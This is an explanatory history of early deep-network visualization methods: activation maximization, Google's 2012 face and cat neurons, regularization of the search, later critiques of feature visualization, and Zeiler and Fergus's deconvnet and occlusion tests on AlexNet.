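# Early Visualization of Deep Neural Networks, 2009 to 2013: Activation Maximization, the Cat Neuron, Deconvolution and Saliency Maps

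## Activation maximization and the first views of deeper layers, 2009

Neural network visualization is the practice of making pictures that show what the inner parts of an artificial neural network respond to. Training a network on examples produces a long table of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading it. The error rate on a test measures how often the network's answers are wrong, but not how the network computes them. Between 2009 and 2013, a few research groups developed the first general visualization methods for networks that process images. One method searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen inner part, another runs the network in reverse from that part back to the pixels, and a third marks every pixel of a photograph by its influence on the final answer. The search method came first, and Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named it activation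 maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the Université de Montréal.

### Units, weights and gradients

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. The pixels are the bottom layer, the top layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers, of which a deep network has several. For each input, a unit above the bottom layer computes one number, its activation. It multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the networks of 2009 that curve was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which maps any sum a to a number between 0 and 1.

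Training a network means adjusting its weights, which requires a gradient. A gradient lists the slope of some quantity with respect to each number that can be changed. Moving all the numbers a small way along the gradient raises the quantity as fast as possible, and moving them the opposite way lowers it. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce a network's error, in which the calculation runs backwards from the output, layer by layer. Continuing it one step past the first layer's weights gives a slope for every pixel, which is almost all that activation maximization needs.

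The image networks of later years relied on three more operations, none of which the Montréal networks used. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Pooling replaces the values in a small neighbourhood with a single summary value, such as the largest of them. Rectification sets negative values to zero.

A unit in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel, so one can display its weights as an image, called its filter. Researchers did this routinely by 2009. Networks trained on handwritten digits tended to have filters shaped like pen strokes, while those trained on photographs tended to have edge detectors, which look like short striped patches that fade out at the rim (Gabor filters). This method doesn't work for the second layer. A second-layer unit's weights apply to first-layer units, which have no natural arrangement as an image. The first-layer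 units also apply a nonlinear function, the sigmoid, to their weighted sums of the pixels, so no single set of pixel weights describes what the second-layer unit does.

### Networks that learned one layer at a time

The networks in the 2009 report learned mostly without labels because, at the time, training a deep network on labelled images in one go worked badly. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) measured the problem by training digit classifiers from 400 different random settings of the initial weights. Without unsupervised pre-training, the test error went up once the network had more than two hidden layers, and they could not train a network with five at all. They thought the main difficulty was that the lower layers have to supply good inputs to upper layers that are still changing.

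The remedy, from 2006, was to train each layer separately to capture the structure of its input, freeze it, and train the next layer on its output. Only the final round of training, over the whole stack, used labels. With this preparation, the error fell steadily as networks grew from one hidden layer to four.

Erhan and colleagues examined two networks of this kind, a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder. A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer probability models. Given the values in one layer, the model gives the probability that each unit in the other is on. Because the links work in both directions, the finished stack can also run downwards to generate images. A stacked denoising autoencoder cannot do this. Each of its layers learns to restore an input in which the experimenters have set a random subset of the values to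 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that the layer does not merely learn to copy.

### The search for a unit's best input

An obvious way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a whole dataset through the network and keep the top images, the ones that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues considered this and found it wanting. Somebody has to decide how many images to keep and then work out what they have in common, and often only some part of each image is responsible for the high activation. Besides, there is no need to stay within the dataset. One can treat the pixels themselves as the unknowns and solve

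maximize h_ij(x) over all inputs x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where h_ij(x) is the activation of unit i in layer j for the input x, and the weights stay as training left them. The symbol ‖x‖ stands for the length, or norm, of the input: the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without a fixed norm the problem would often have no answer, since one could make a good pattern ever more intense and drive the unit ever higher. The activation here is the sum before the sigmoid. That choice does not move the maximum, because the sigmoid always rises with its argument.

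The search starts from noise, with every pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1. The program computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, takes a step along it, and rescales the image to norm ρ, which Erhan and colleagues set to the average norm of the examples in the dataset. It repeats this process until the activation no longer rises by much, though elsewhere their report gives the stopping rule as a maximum number of steps. The step size needs tuning, but one value worked for all the units in a layer. Forcing the pixels to stay between 0 and 1, as in a real digit image, made the results worse, so the finished pattern may contain values outside that range. Erhan and colleagues accepted this because they wanted something like a filter.

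For a first-layer unit, one can check the result by hand. Suppose a unit has two input pixels, weights (3, 4) and no bias, and ρ = 1. Its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The search starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. A step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to norm 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next round gives 4.56. The search converges to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5 and any further step only lengthens the vector, which the rescaling undoes. That point is the weight vector divided by its length, so in the first layer the method returns the filter that people were already printing. The method can also produce pictures for units in deeper layers, where there is no such filter to print.

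In higher layers, the gradient depends on the input, and a unit's activation may have many local maxima. The starting point determines which one gradient ascent reaches. If different starting points lead to different patterns, Erhan and colleagues proposed averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

### Two other ways to picture a deep unit

The same report describes two other methods tried on the same networks. One works only for models that can generate images, such as deep belief networks. It fixes ("clamps") the chosen unit at 1 and lets the layer containing it and the layer below repeatedly update each other at random. Every hundred rounds, it runs the network down to the pixels and records the image. The recorded images show what the model generates when that unit is on, and they can be averaged into a single picture. The method needs almost no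 tuning, but it depends on the random updates reaching every kind of image that goes with the unit, which they do not always do.

Bayes' rule connects this with activation maximization. Write p(on | x) for the probability that the unit is on given the image x. Then

p(on | x) = p(x | on) · p(on) / p(x).

Activation maximization looks, approximately, for the image x that maximizes p(on | x), the probability that the unit is on given that image. Sampling instead draws images from p(x | on). By Bayes' rule, p(on | x) is proportional to p(x | on) / p(x). If nearly all the samples are close to one image, p(on | x) is near zero everywhere else, and both methods find that image. When the samples are more varied, the methods give different results, because dividing by p(x) favours images that are rare in general but associated with this unit. In the experiments, the samples and their averages looked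 like whole digits, while activation maximization produced fragments. Erhan and colleagues thought the fragments might represent the single unit more accurately, because a whole digit also reflects all the other units that took part in generating it.

The other method, published by Lee, Ekanadham and Ng in 2008, pictures a second-layer unit by adding up the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it, each multiplied by its connection weight. In their network, which had learned from natural images, the sums looked like corner detectors. The procedure takes little computation, but someone must choose how many filters to include (Erhan and colleagues settled on 100, by eye), and it leaves out the sigmoid between the layers.

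The gradient shows the effect of that omission. Let v_k be the second-layer unit's weight on first-layer unit k, and s_k the sigmoid output of unit k, so that the second-layer unit's activation is the sum over k of v_k · s_k. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then the sum of the first-layer filters, each multiplied by v_k · s_k(1 − s_k). The factor s_k(1 − s_k) is 0.25 when a unit is halfway on and falls towards zero as the unit approaches fully on or fully off. As long as no first-layer unit comes near either extreme, these factors are all similar and the gradient points roughly along Lee's weighted sum. Under those conditions, adding the filters amounts to taking a single uphill step, whereas activation maximization recalculates the direction after every step.

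### What the pictures showed

The experiments used two collections of small images. The first held 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, made by randomly stretching and bending digits from the standard MNIST set. The second held 100,000 patches of natural images, 12×12 pixels each. For each unit, the search ran from nine random starts and kept the pattern with the highest activation.

Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern and reached similar activations. Erhan and colleagues called this their main finding and were clearly surprised, since a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and would be expected to have many peaks. They wrote that either "we are consistently lucky" or the units in these networks tend to have one dominant peak. The published evidence is limited to the nine results for each of four third-layer autoencoder units per dataset,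 and the report mentions the comparison of activations without printing it.

A pattern that excites its own unit is of little use as a description if it also excites every other unit. To test for this, the authors fed the best pattern for each unit into the network and recorded the activations of all the units in a square grid, with patterns as rows and units as columns. They normalized across the columns so that units that respond to nearly everything would not dominate the grid. The large values lay along the diagonal, where each pattern is paired with its own unit, and the authors concluded that the patterns were "mostly specific to a particular unit".

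Some of the patterns for third-layer units in the digit networks looked almost like digits. With natural image patches, second-layer units of the deep belief network responded most strongly to gratings, while second- and third-layer units of the autoencoder responded most strongly to corners and other compound shapes. The researchers had no objective measure for comparing the three methods, so they judged the images by eye. They thought activation maximization gave the sharpest and most interesting images, and that adding filters together recovered only parts of the same features.

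The most useful comparison between layers came from the deep belief network trained on natural image patches. Its first-layer filters were poor, without the clean local edges that people took as a sign of a good model. Researchers usually inspected only the first layer and might have discarded the model on that basis, but its second layer contained edge detectors and gratings.

Erhan and colleagues hoped that techniques such as activation maximization would help researchers "understand more of how and why deep architectures work", and they wanted to compare networks before and after training with labels. They did this in a 2010 paper. In a deep belief network that had learned deformed digits, they found strokes in the first layer, parts of digits in the second and entire digits in the third. Another 7.5 million training steps with labels hardly changed the pictures, and the changes were mostly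 in the third layer. In a network without layer-by-layer pretraining, the second and third layers were much harder to interpret. They considered these results consistent with their hypothesis that pretraining locks the weights into a region that ordinary training does not reach. They compared the pictures by eye and used only one random initialization, though the pictures for the standard digit set looked similar. They also acknowledged that a single image cannot fully represent a unit, since it leaves out the other patterns to which the unit responds.

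In 2009, activation maximization already failed to find a single optimum on natural patches of 20×20 pixels, and clamped sampling produced so many different kinds of sample that their average meant nothing. Erhan and colleagues suspected that digits and 12×12 patches are simple enough for the methods to work and that larger patches are not. Pixel count alone cannot explain the difference, because a digit image has 784 pixels and a 20×20 patch only 400, but larger patches can also contain a greater variety of things. Erhan and colleagues doubted that a unit in a network for large images could be represented by a simple picture, though they expected convolutional networks to help. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) ran the same search on images of 200×200 pixels in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, and later researchers added terms to the objective that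 favour natural-looking results.

### Forerunners

Erhan and colleagues wrote that activation maximization was new, as far as they knew. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, also credit them with introducing it. The idea of describing a cell by the stimulus it responds to most strongly is much older and comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a certain position and angle.

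Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, applied this practice to a computer model. Each unit was a degree-two polynomial in the pixel values. The learning rule, slow feature analysis, selected the polynomials whose output varied most slowly as a small window moved, rotated and zoomed over natural images. For each unit they computed the "optimal excitatory stimulus", the input of fixed norm that produced the strongest response, with the norm set to the mean norm of the training inputs. Activation maximization used the same objective in 2009, including the same choice of the norm ρ. Nearly all of the first hundred units responded most strongly to Gabor-like patterns, much as cells in the visual cortex do.

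Berkes and Wiskott (2006) solved the problem differently. In *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, they wrote a unit as g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c, where H is a table of coefficients for pairs of pixels, f is a list of coefficients for single pixels and c is a constant. At the maximum, x must equal (λI − H)⁻¹f for some number λ, where I is the identity matrix. The norm of this x shrinks steadily as λ grows, so a simple search over λ finds the one value that gives the required norm. This method needs no random starts and cannot stop at a false peak, but the formula holds only for polynomials of this kind. Berkes and Wiskott expected most of their methods to carry over to other nonlinear functions, and they showed that each of their units is equivalent to a small two-layer network, but they did not extend the work to deep networks.

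The other half of the method, gradient ascent on the input with the weights held fixed, dates from 1986. In *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, Williams trained a small network to pronounce seven three-letter words, then ran it backwards to spell them. Given a target sound, the program passed the error back to the letter units and adjusted their activations, typically for 50 rounds, until the network's output matched. The sounds were presented one at a time. Because "car" and "con" have the same vowel sound in this scheme, only the last consonant could determine the spelling, which it did every time.

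Others found the procedure independently. Linden (1992) gives a short history in the Usenet post *Re: Network Inversion*, beginning with Williams and continuing with experiments on handwritten digits that Linden and Jörg Kindermann ran in 1988 and 1989. They also noticed that inversion easily produces counterexamples very near the boundary between two classes, which a person could label correctly and add to the training set. By 1990 the idea was familiar enough that Rossen compared a new technique with "previously proposed iterative methods" in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*.

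Most of this work aimed to find an input that would produce a desired output, for instance to steer a robot arm. But Kindermann and Linden (1989), in *Detection of Minimal Microfeatures by Internal Feedback*, had a purpose close to that of the 2009 work. They used error signals, combined with "input decay", to change the input of a letter-recognition network, and found the parts of a letter that the network used to tell it from others. They saw this as a first step towards systems that can explain themselves.

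Gradient-based inversion anticipated the algorithm, and Berkes and Wiskott anticipated the objective. The 2009 report cites neither. Erhan and colleagues can fairly claim to have combined a norm-limited gradient search for any hidden unit in any layer of a deep network with two tests. These checked whether different starting points led to the same pattern and whether each pattern was specific to its unit.

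Berkes and Wiskott had earlier given a warning that the 2009 report lacks. They pointed out that a unit's optimal stimulus may lie in a region of the input space where real inputs rarely fall. The stimulus would then be an artificial pattern that pushes the unit into an uncommon state, while quite different stimuli account for most of its everyday activity. They said one sign of this is a response to the optimal stimulus far outside the unit's normal range.

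## Google's face and cat neurons, 2012, and what a neuron's best image proves

Le and colleagues, from Google and Stanford University, wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabelled images. Researchers usually trained face detectors on large collections of images in which people had marked the faces, often with a box around each one. Networks trained without labels had mostly learned to detect edges and blobs. The team suspected that this was partly because researchers kept their networks and datasets small enough to train in a reasonable time.

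The idea came from neuroscience, where a "grandmother neuron" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one specific but complex thing, such as one's grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a fictional surgeon who removed the cells holding a patient's memory of his mother and then moved on to grandmother cells. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed similar cells, which he called "gnostic units". According to Barwich, neuroscientists mostly forgot about grandmother cells without disproving them, and never settled whether such a cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to any.

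Recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains later revived the idea. One cell responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series. A review of such cells, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, concludes that they do not act alone and that an assembly of them represents each concept. Le and colleagues thought that a face neuron learned without labels would show that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces just by seeing many of them.

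### Training on ten million video frames

The training set consisted of one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The frames were 200×200-pixel colour images, while similar work at the time typically used 32×32. To estimate how common faces were, the team ran a standard face detector on 100,000 random 60×60-pixel patches and found faces in fewer than 3% of them.

The network was an autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its own input. It had three stages, each with the same three steps. In the filtering step, each unit computed a weighted sum over a small window, 18×18 pixels in the first stage. L2 pooling then took the square root of the sum of the squared filter outputs in a 5×5 neighbourhood, so that a small shift in the image changed the result only a little. Finally, local contrast normalization subtracted the average of the neighbouring values from each value and divided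 by their overall size. Unlike a convolutional network, it had separate weights at every position. There were 1 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as in other large networks of the time. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

For each stage, training looked for the weights that

minimize Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) )

where xᵢ is the stage's input for example i. W₁ contains the filters, and W₂ contains the weights that turn the filter outputs back into an input. The first term is therefore the reconstruction error. In the second term, Hⱼ is the fixed set of weights with which pooling unit j adds up the squared filter outputs, and ε is a constant inside the square root. This term penalizes the total output of the pooling units, so it favours sparse solutions in which most of them stay near zero. The constant λ, which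 Le and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how much sparsity counts against accurate reconstruction.

The square root also affects which filters end up in the same pool. Suppose an image activates two filters with a value of 1 each. Leaving out ε, the penalty is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, if they share a pool, and 1 + 1 = 2 if they don't. Training therefore tends to group filters that are active together, without any term in the objective for faces, and the pooling unit comes to respond to several related patterns.

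### Finding the best face neuron

Le and colleagues used labels only after this training, to find out what the neurons had learned. Their test set of 37,000 images contained 13,026 faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection, and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. For every neuron, they found the lowest and highest activation on the test set and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between them. They used each threshold to sort the images into faces and non-faces. A neuron's score was its accuracy at the best threshold, and the published result is the score of the best neuron in the network.

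They did the same for cat faces and human bodies, using test sets with the same proportion of positive images.

| Concept | Always answering "no" | Best neuron, random weights | Best linear filter | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.6% |

The running text of the same paper gives 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats. The linear filters were 100,000 random patches from the training images. Le and colleagues compared each patch directly with every test image and kept the one that separated the classes best.

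The neuron's 81.7% accuracy on 37,000 images means it made about 6,770 errors. The best linear filter made about 9,620, and always answering "no face" would make 13,026. Making roughly half as many errors as that fixed answer is impressive for a unit trained without labels but poor for a face detector.

Picking the best neuron and threshold on the same images used for scoring inflates the result, though probably not by much, since the network with random weights went through the same selection and reached only 67.0%. A more serious worry is that the faces and the distractors came from different collections, so a neuron could score well by detecting differences in framing or style. A control experiment suggests that this isn't the main explanation. The team removed every training image in which a standard detector found a face and retrained the network, and the best neuron then scored only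 72.5%, slightly below the best linear filter. If style alone had separated the two collections, removing faces from the training set should have lowered the score much less. The original neuron also kept responding when the researchers shifted, resized and rotated faces, though they used only ten faces for each of these tests.

In 2013 Coates, Huval and colleagues trained networks of the same size in a couple of days on just three machines with graphics processors (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). They also repeated the face experiment with larger networks. The best neuron reached 88% in a network with 1.8 billion weights and 86.5% in one with 11 billion, so size alone did not keep improving the neurons.

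### The cat in the newspapers

The paper is mainly about faces, but the public heard about the cat. Markoff (2012), in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, told readers of the New York Times that the network "taught itself to recognize cats". The article quoted Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, as saying that it "basically invented the concept of a cat". Andrew Ng, the other leader, was more careful and called the comparison between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful". On Google's blog, Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, compared the network to a "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week. The magazine The Week ran the headline *Did Google just give birth to artificial intelligence?*

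The cat neuron was the weakest of the three. It misclassified about a quarter of its test images, while always answering "no cat" would have misclassified 35%. Markoff also reported that the network had roughly doubled the previous accuracy at recognizing 20,000 kinds of object. That figure came from a separate experiment in which the team trained the network further, using labels. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with the previous best of 9.3%. The same network trained with labels from a random start reached 13.6%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on unsupervised learning. A Google employee who admired the work pointed out in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* that the system still failed 85% of the time on this very hard test.

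*The Great A.I. Awakening* (The New York Times, 2016) adds a detail missing from the 2012 coverage, that the network also responded strongly to a pattern that looked like a cross between an ottoman and a goat. The cat became famous because people recognized it, and the researchers had searched for it using a labelled set of cat pictures.

### What the two pictures could confirm

To check what the face neuron had learned, Le and colleagues printed the 48 test images that activated it most, along with an image they made by activation maximization with its norm fixed at 1. They wrote that the results "confirm that the tested neuron indeed learns the concept of faces".

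The top images add little to the accuracy figure. The team had chosen this neuron because its high activations coincided with faces in this same test set, so faces were likely to rank highest. The 48 top images are also only 0.13% of the set, so all of them can be faces even though the neuron misclassifies thousands of others.

The optimized image is better evidence, because the search adjusts pixels without copying any photograph. If the result looks like a face, a face-like pattern drives the neuron strongly. But the image cannot show how the neuron responds to everything else, or how much of a face it takes to activate it. Histograms in the appendix of Le and colleagues' paper are more informative for this purpose. They show the neuron's activation over the whole test set, with faces tending to lie above zero and other images below it, though the two groups overlap somewhat.

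The overlap matters more when faces are rare. If the neuron classified 81.7% of faces and 81.7% of non-faces correctly (the paper gives only the combined figure), then in a set of 1,000 images where 30 contained a face, it would flag about 25 of the faces and about 178 other images. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more faces. The neuron's selectivity for faces is statistical, and falls well short of a concept of a face.

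### Keeping the search away from noise

The plain search worked less well on the convolutional networks that came next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that it tends to produce an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the unit still responds to strongly. They consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

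They do not fully understand the cause, but they think an important part of it is that convolutional networks skip positions. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are each covered twice, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 are covered only once. When the gradient runs back to the image, every other pixel therefore tends to receive more of it, and repeated steps can build this difference up into a fine checkerboard. Pooling has a similar effect.

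Researchers have tried three main remedies. The simplest is to penalize high frequencies, or rapid changes from pixel to pixel. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the search produces the smoother row unless the noisy one raises the activation enough to outweigh its larger penalty. In the same year Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune blurred the image during the search, which has much the same effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, because those are high-frequency.

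Another remedy is to require that the image still activate the neuron strongly after small random changes. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly, so patterns that depend on exact pixel positions gain little. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and resized them by up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. They also had the search adjust the strengths of wave patterns of different frequencies instead of individual pixels. This made the pictures much better, though they could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also changed which images it found.

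The strongest remedy is a learned prior, a second model trained on real images that keeps the search among realistic ones. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues searched over the inputs of an image generator, so every candidate was an image the generator could produce. This method produces the most lifelike pictures, but they are hard to interpret because a convincing eye or ear may come from the generator and not from the unit under study.

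With any of these remedies, the search looks for the input that excites the unit most among those that the researchers' penalty or prior favours, rather than among all possible inputs. This is usually more useful, but the result depends partly on the researchers' choices.

Even a clean picture may mislead about what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimized image shows eyes and the downward curves of a dog's head. When they generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

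### Testing whether the pictures reflect normal operation

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a network processes optimized images the same way it processes photographs. They used the last-layer units of Inception-V1, an image classifier from Google. Each of these units stands for one known class. If the optimized image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

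For each layer, they ranked the units by activation and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the rankings for two images agreed. They rescaled the result so that 1 is the typical agreement between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the agreement between photographs of different classes. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored close to 0, meaning that photographs of cats resembled the optimized cat about as little as they resembled photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The similarity rose in the last third, as it eventually must, because the images are optimized to activate the final unit. Other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

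Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence, a test of one method on the output units of one network, is somewhat too narrow to support that. An optimized image may also differ from a photograph in colour and fine texture while still showing the object correctly. They accept this for the early layers but point out that the mismatch extends to middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. A picture meant to show how the network recognizes cats ought to resemble a photograph of a cat in those layers.

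They also prove a limit that better regularization cannot remove. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1, and suppose that a perfect visualization shows the images with the lowest and highest activation, along with both values. For any other image, guessing the midpoint between the two values is wrong by at most half the range, and no other way of predicting from the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. This remains true even if one knows that f is a neural network, or that it only ever rises or only ever falls.

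Two simple functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 show why:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both functions have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. If x measured how closely an image resembles a perfect face, f would describe a unit that responds only to near-perfect faces, and g a unit that responds to almost anything with a trace of a face.

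The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't establish how often trained units with the same extremes behave so differently between them. Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument also applies to sets of top images from a dataset, since two functions can share their five or ten highest points. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its ordinary behaviour. They advise using feature visualization to explore and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples.

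The method's defenders had already recommended much the same combination. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization "by itself" would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. They still defended it because photographs contain many things that merely occur together, and optimization can separate what drives a unit from what only accompanies it. Dataset examples can show how a unit responds across its whole range of activations, not only at the extremes. Experiments with people give the optimized images less support. Geirhos and colleagues cite two studies from 2021. Borowski and colleagues found synthetic images significantly less informative about a unit's activation than natural ones, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that synthetic images gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives did.

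Researchers still use activation maximization, often on new targets. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as features, few of which are active at once. It combines total variation with random transformations, two of the remedies from a decade earlier. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does something similar but adds a penalty that promotes dark backgrounds, so a dark background in its pictures is not evidence about the feature. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that hand-designed regularizers may introduce outside bias, and proposes EnergyDPS to replace them.

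The face neuron has a close parallel in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which ran the search on a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region known to respond to faces, different starting points all led to face-like images, but the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper warns against inferring what a region "really encodes" from such extreme patterns, and recommends choosing representative images by looking at several runs instead of taking the highest activation. This gives clearer illustrations, but someone who picks the most face-like image cannot then use it as evidence that the region prefers faces.

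## Deconvolution and saliency maps for image classifiers, 2013

In 2012 a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs won the annual ImageNet contest, in which entrants sorted photographs into 1,000 classes with five guesses per photograph. The winner's five guesses missed the right class 16.4% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features (ImageNet, 2012). The winning network, later known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Unlike the networks of 2009, it learned directly from the labels, without layer-by-layer preparation.

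Nobody could say why AlexNet worked so well. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, argued that without such an explanation, the search for better models was "trial-and-error". They set out to look inside the network and, if possible, improve it.

### From one activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus objected that activation maximization needed a careful choice of starting point and gave no idea of the range of inputs that would activate a unit. Their method instead runs a real photograph through the network, picks one activation, and works backwards to the pattern of pixels that produced it. It does this with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and others had proposed in 2011 as a way of learning without labels. Zeiler and Fergus did not train the deconvnet for this purpose, but reused the filters of the trained network.

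On the way up, each layer filters its input, rectifies the result and, in some layers, pools it. To go back down, the deconvnet keeps the chosen activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and then reverses the three operations in turn:

1. Unpooling. Suppose max pooling reduced a 2×2 block with the values 1, 7, 3 and 2 to the single value 7. That loses the position of the 7, so the program records it on the way up, in what Zeiler and Fergus call a "switch". On the way down, the deconvnet puts the value it is carrying back in that position and zeros in the other three.
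2. Rectification. The deconvnet sets negative values to zero. The reasoning is that activations in the original network are never negative after rectification, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be either.
3. Filtering. Each remaining value adds a copy of the filter, multiplied by that value, at the place where the filter was applied on the way up. Overlapping copies add together. Mathematically, this is the transpose of the original filtering step.

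The result is a reconstruction of the layer below, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels.

Because the switches come from one photograph, the reconstruction resembles a small piece of that photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out. It therefore describes a single activation rather than the full range of what a unit can respond to. To show more of this range, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations of each feature map (the set of units that apply one filter at every position) across the validation images and printed the nine reconstructions next to the original patches.

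Zeiler and Fergus found that second-layer feature maps responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer maps to textures, such as mesh patterns and text. Fourth-layer maps were more specific to particular classes, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs. Fifth-layer maps responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in different poses. They judged these patterns by eye, but they printed a random subset of the feature maps, which gives some protection against picking only the attractive ones.

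For one fifth-layer feature map, the nine top image patches seemed to have little in common. Their reconstructions kept the grass in the background and left out the foreground objects, which suggests that the patches shared grass, something that could only be guessed from the top images alone.

### Finding faults in AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus then applied the method to their own copy of AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies, with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the large stride of the first-layer filters, which were 11×11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time (a stride of 4). They reduced the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the aliasing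 disappeared from the second-layer pictures.

The new network also classified images more accurately than the copy of AlexNet. Its top-5 error, the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong, was 16.5% on the validation set, compared with 18.1% for the copy, or about 800 fewer mistakes on 50,000 images. Averaging the predictions of six networks gave a top-5 error of 14.8% on the test set.

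This is the best practical result of the early visualization work, but the experiment changed several things at once. AlexNet's designers had split the network across two graphics processors, which left gaps in the connections of layers 3 to 5. Zeiler and Fergus filled in those gaps and also used a stride of 2 in the second layer. They did not measure these changes separately, so some of the 1.6 points may be unrelated to the faults they saw. Widening the middle layers, which was not prompted by the visualizations, lowered the error further, to 16.0%.

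### Covering parts of the image

A reconstruction might look convincing and still misrepresent what drives the network. Zeiler and Fergus checked theirs by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording, for each position, the activity of the strongest fifth-layer feature map and the probability of the correct class. This method, now known as occlusion sensitivity, is a good check because it measures the effect of changing the input, without using switches or reversed filters. If the deconvnet has found the right region, covering it should reduce the feature map's activity.

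In the three published examples, covering the part of the image that appeared in the reconstruction lowered the feature map's activity. For a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the reconstruction showed the dog's face. Covering the face with a square sharply lowered both the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". The top prediction stayed "pomeranian" for most other positions of the square, so the square alone does not explain the drop.

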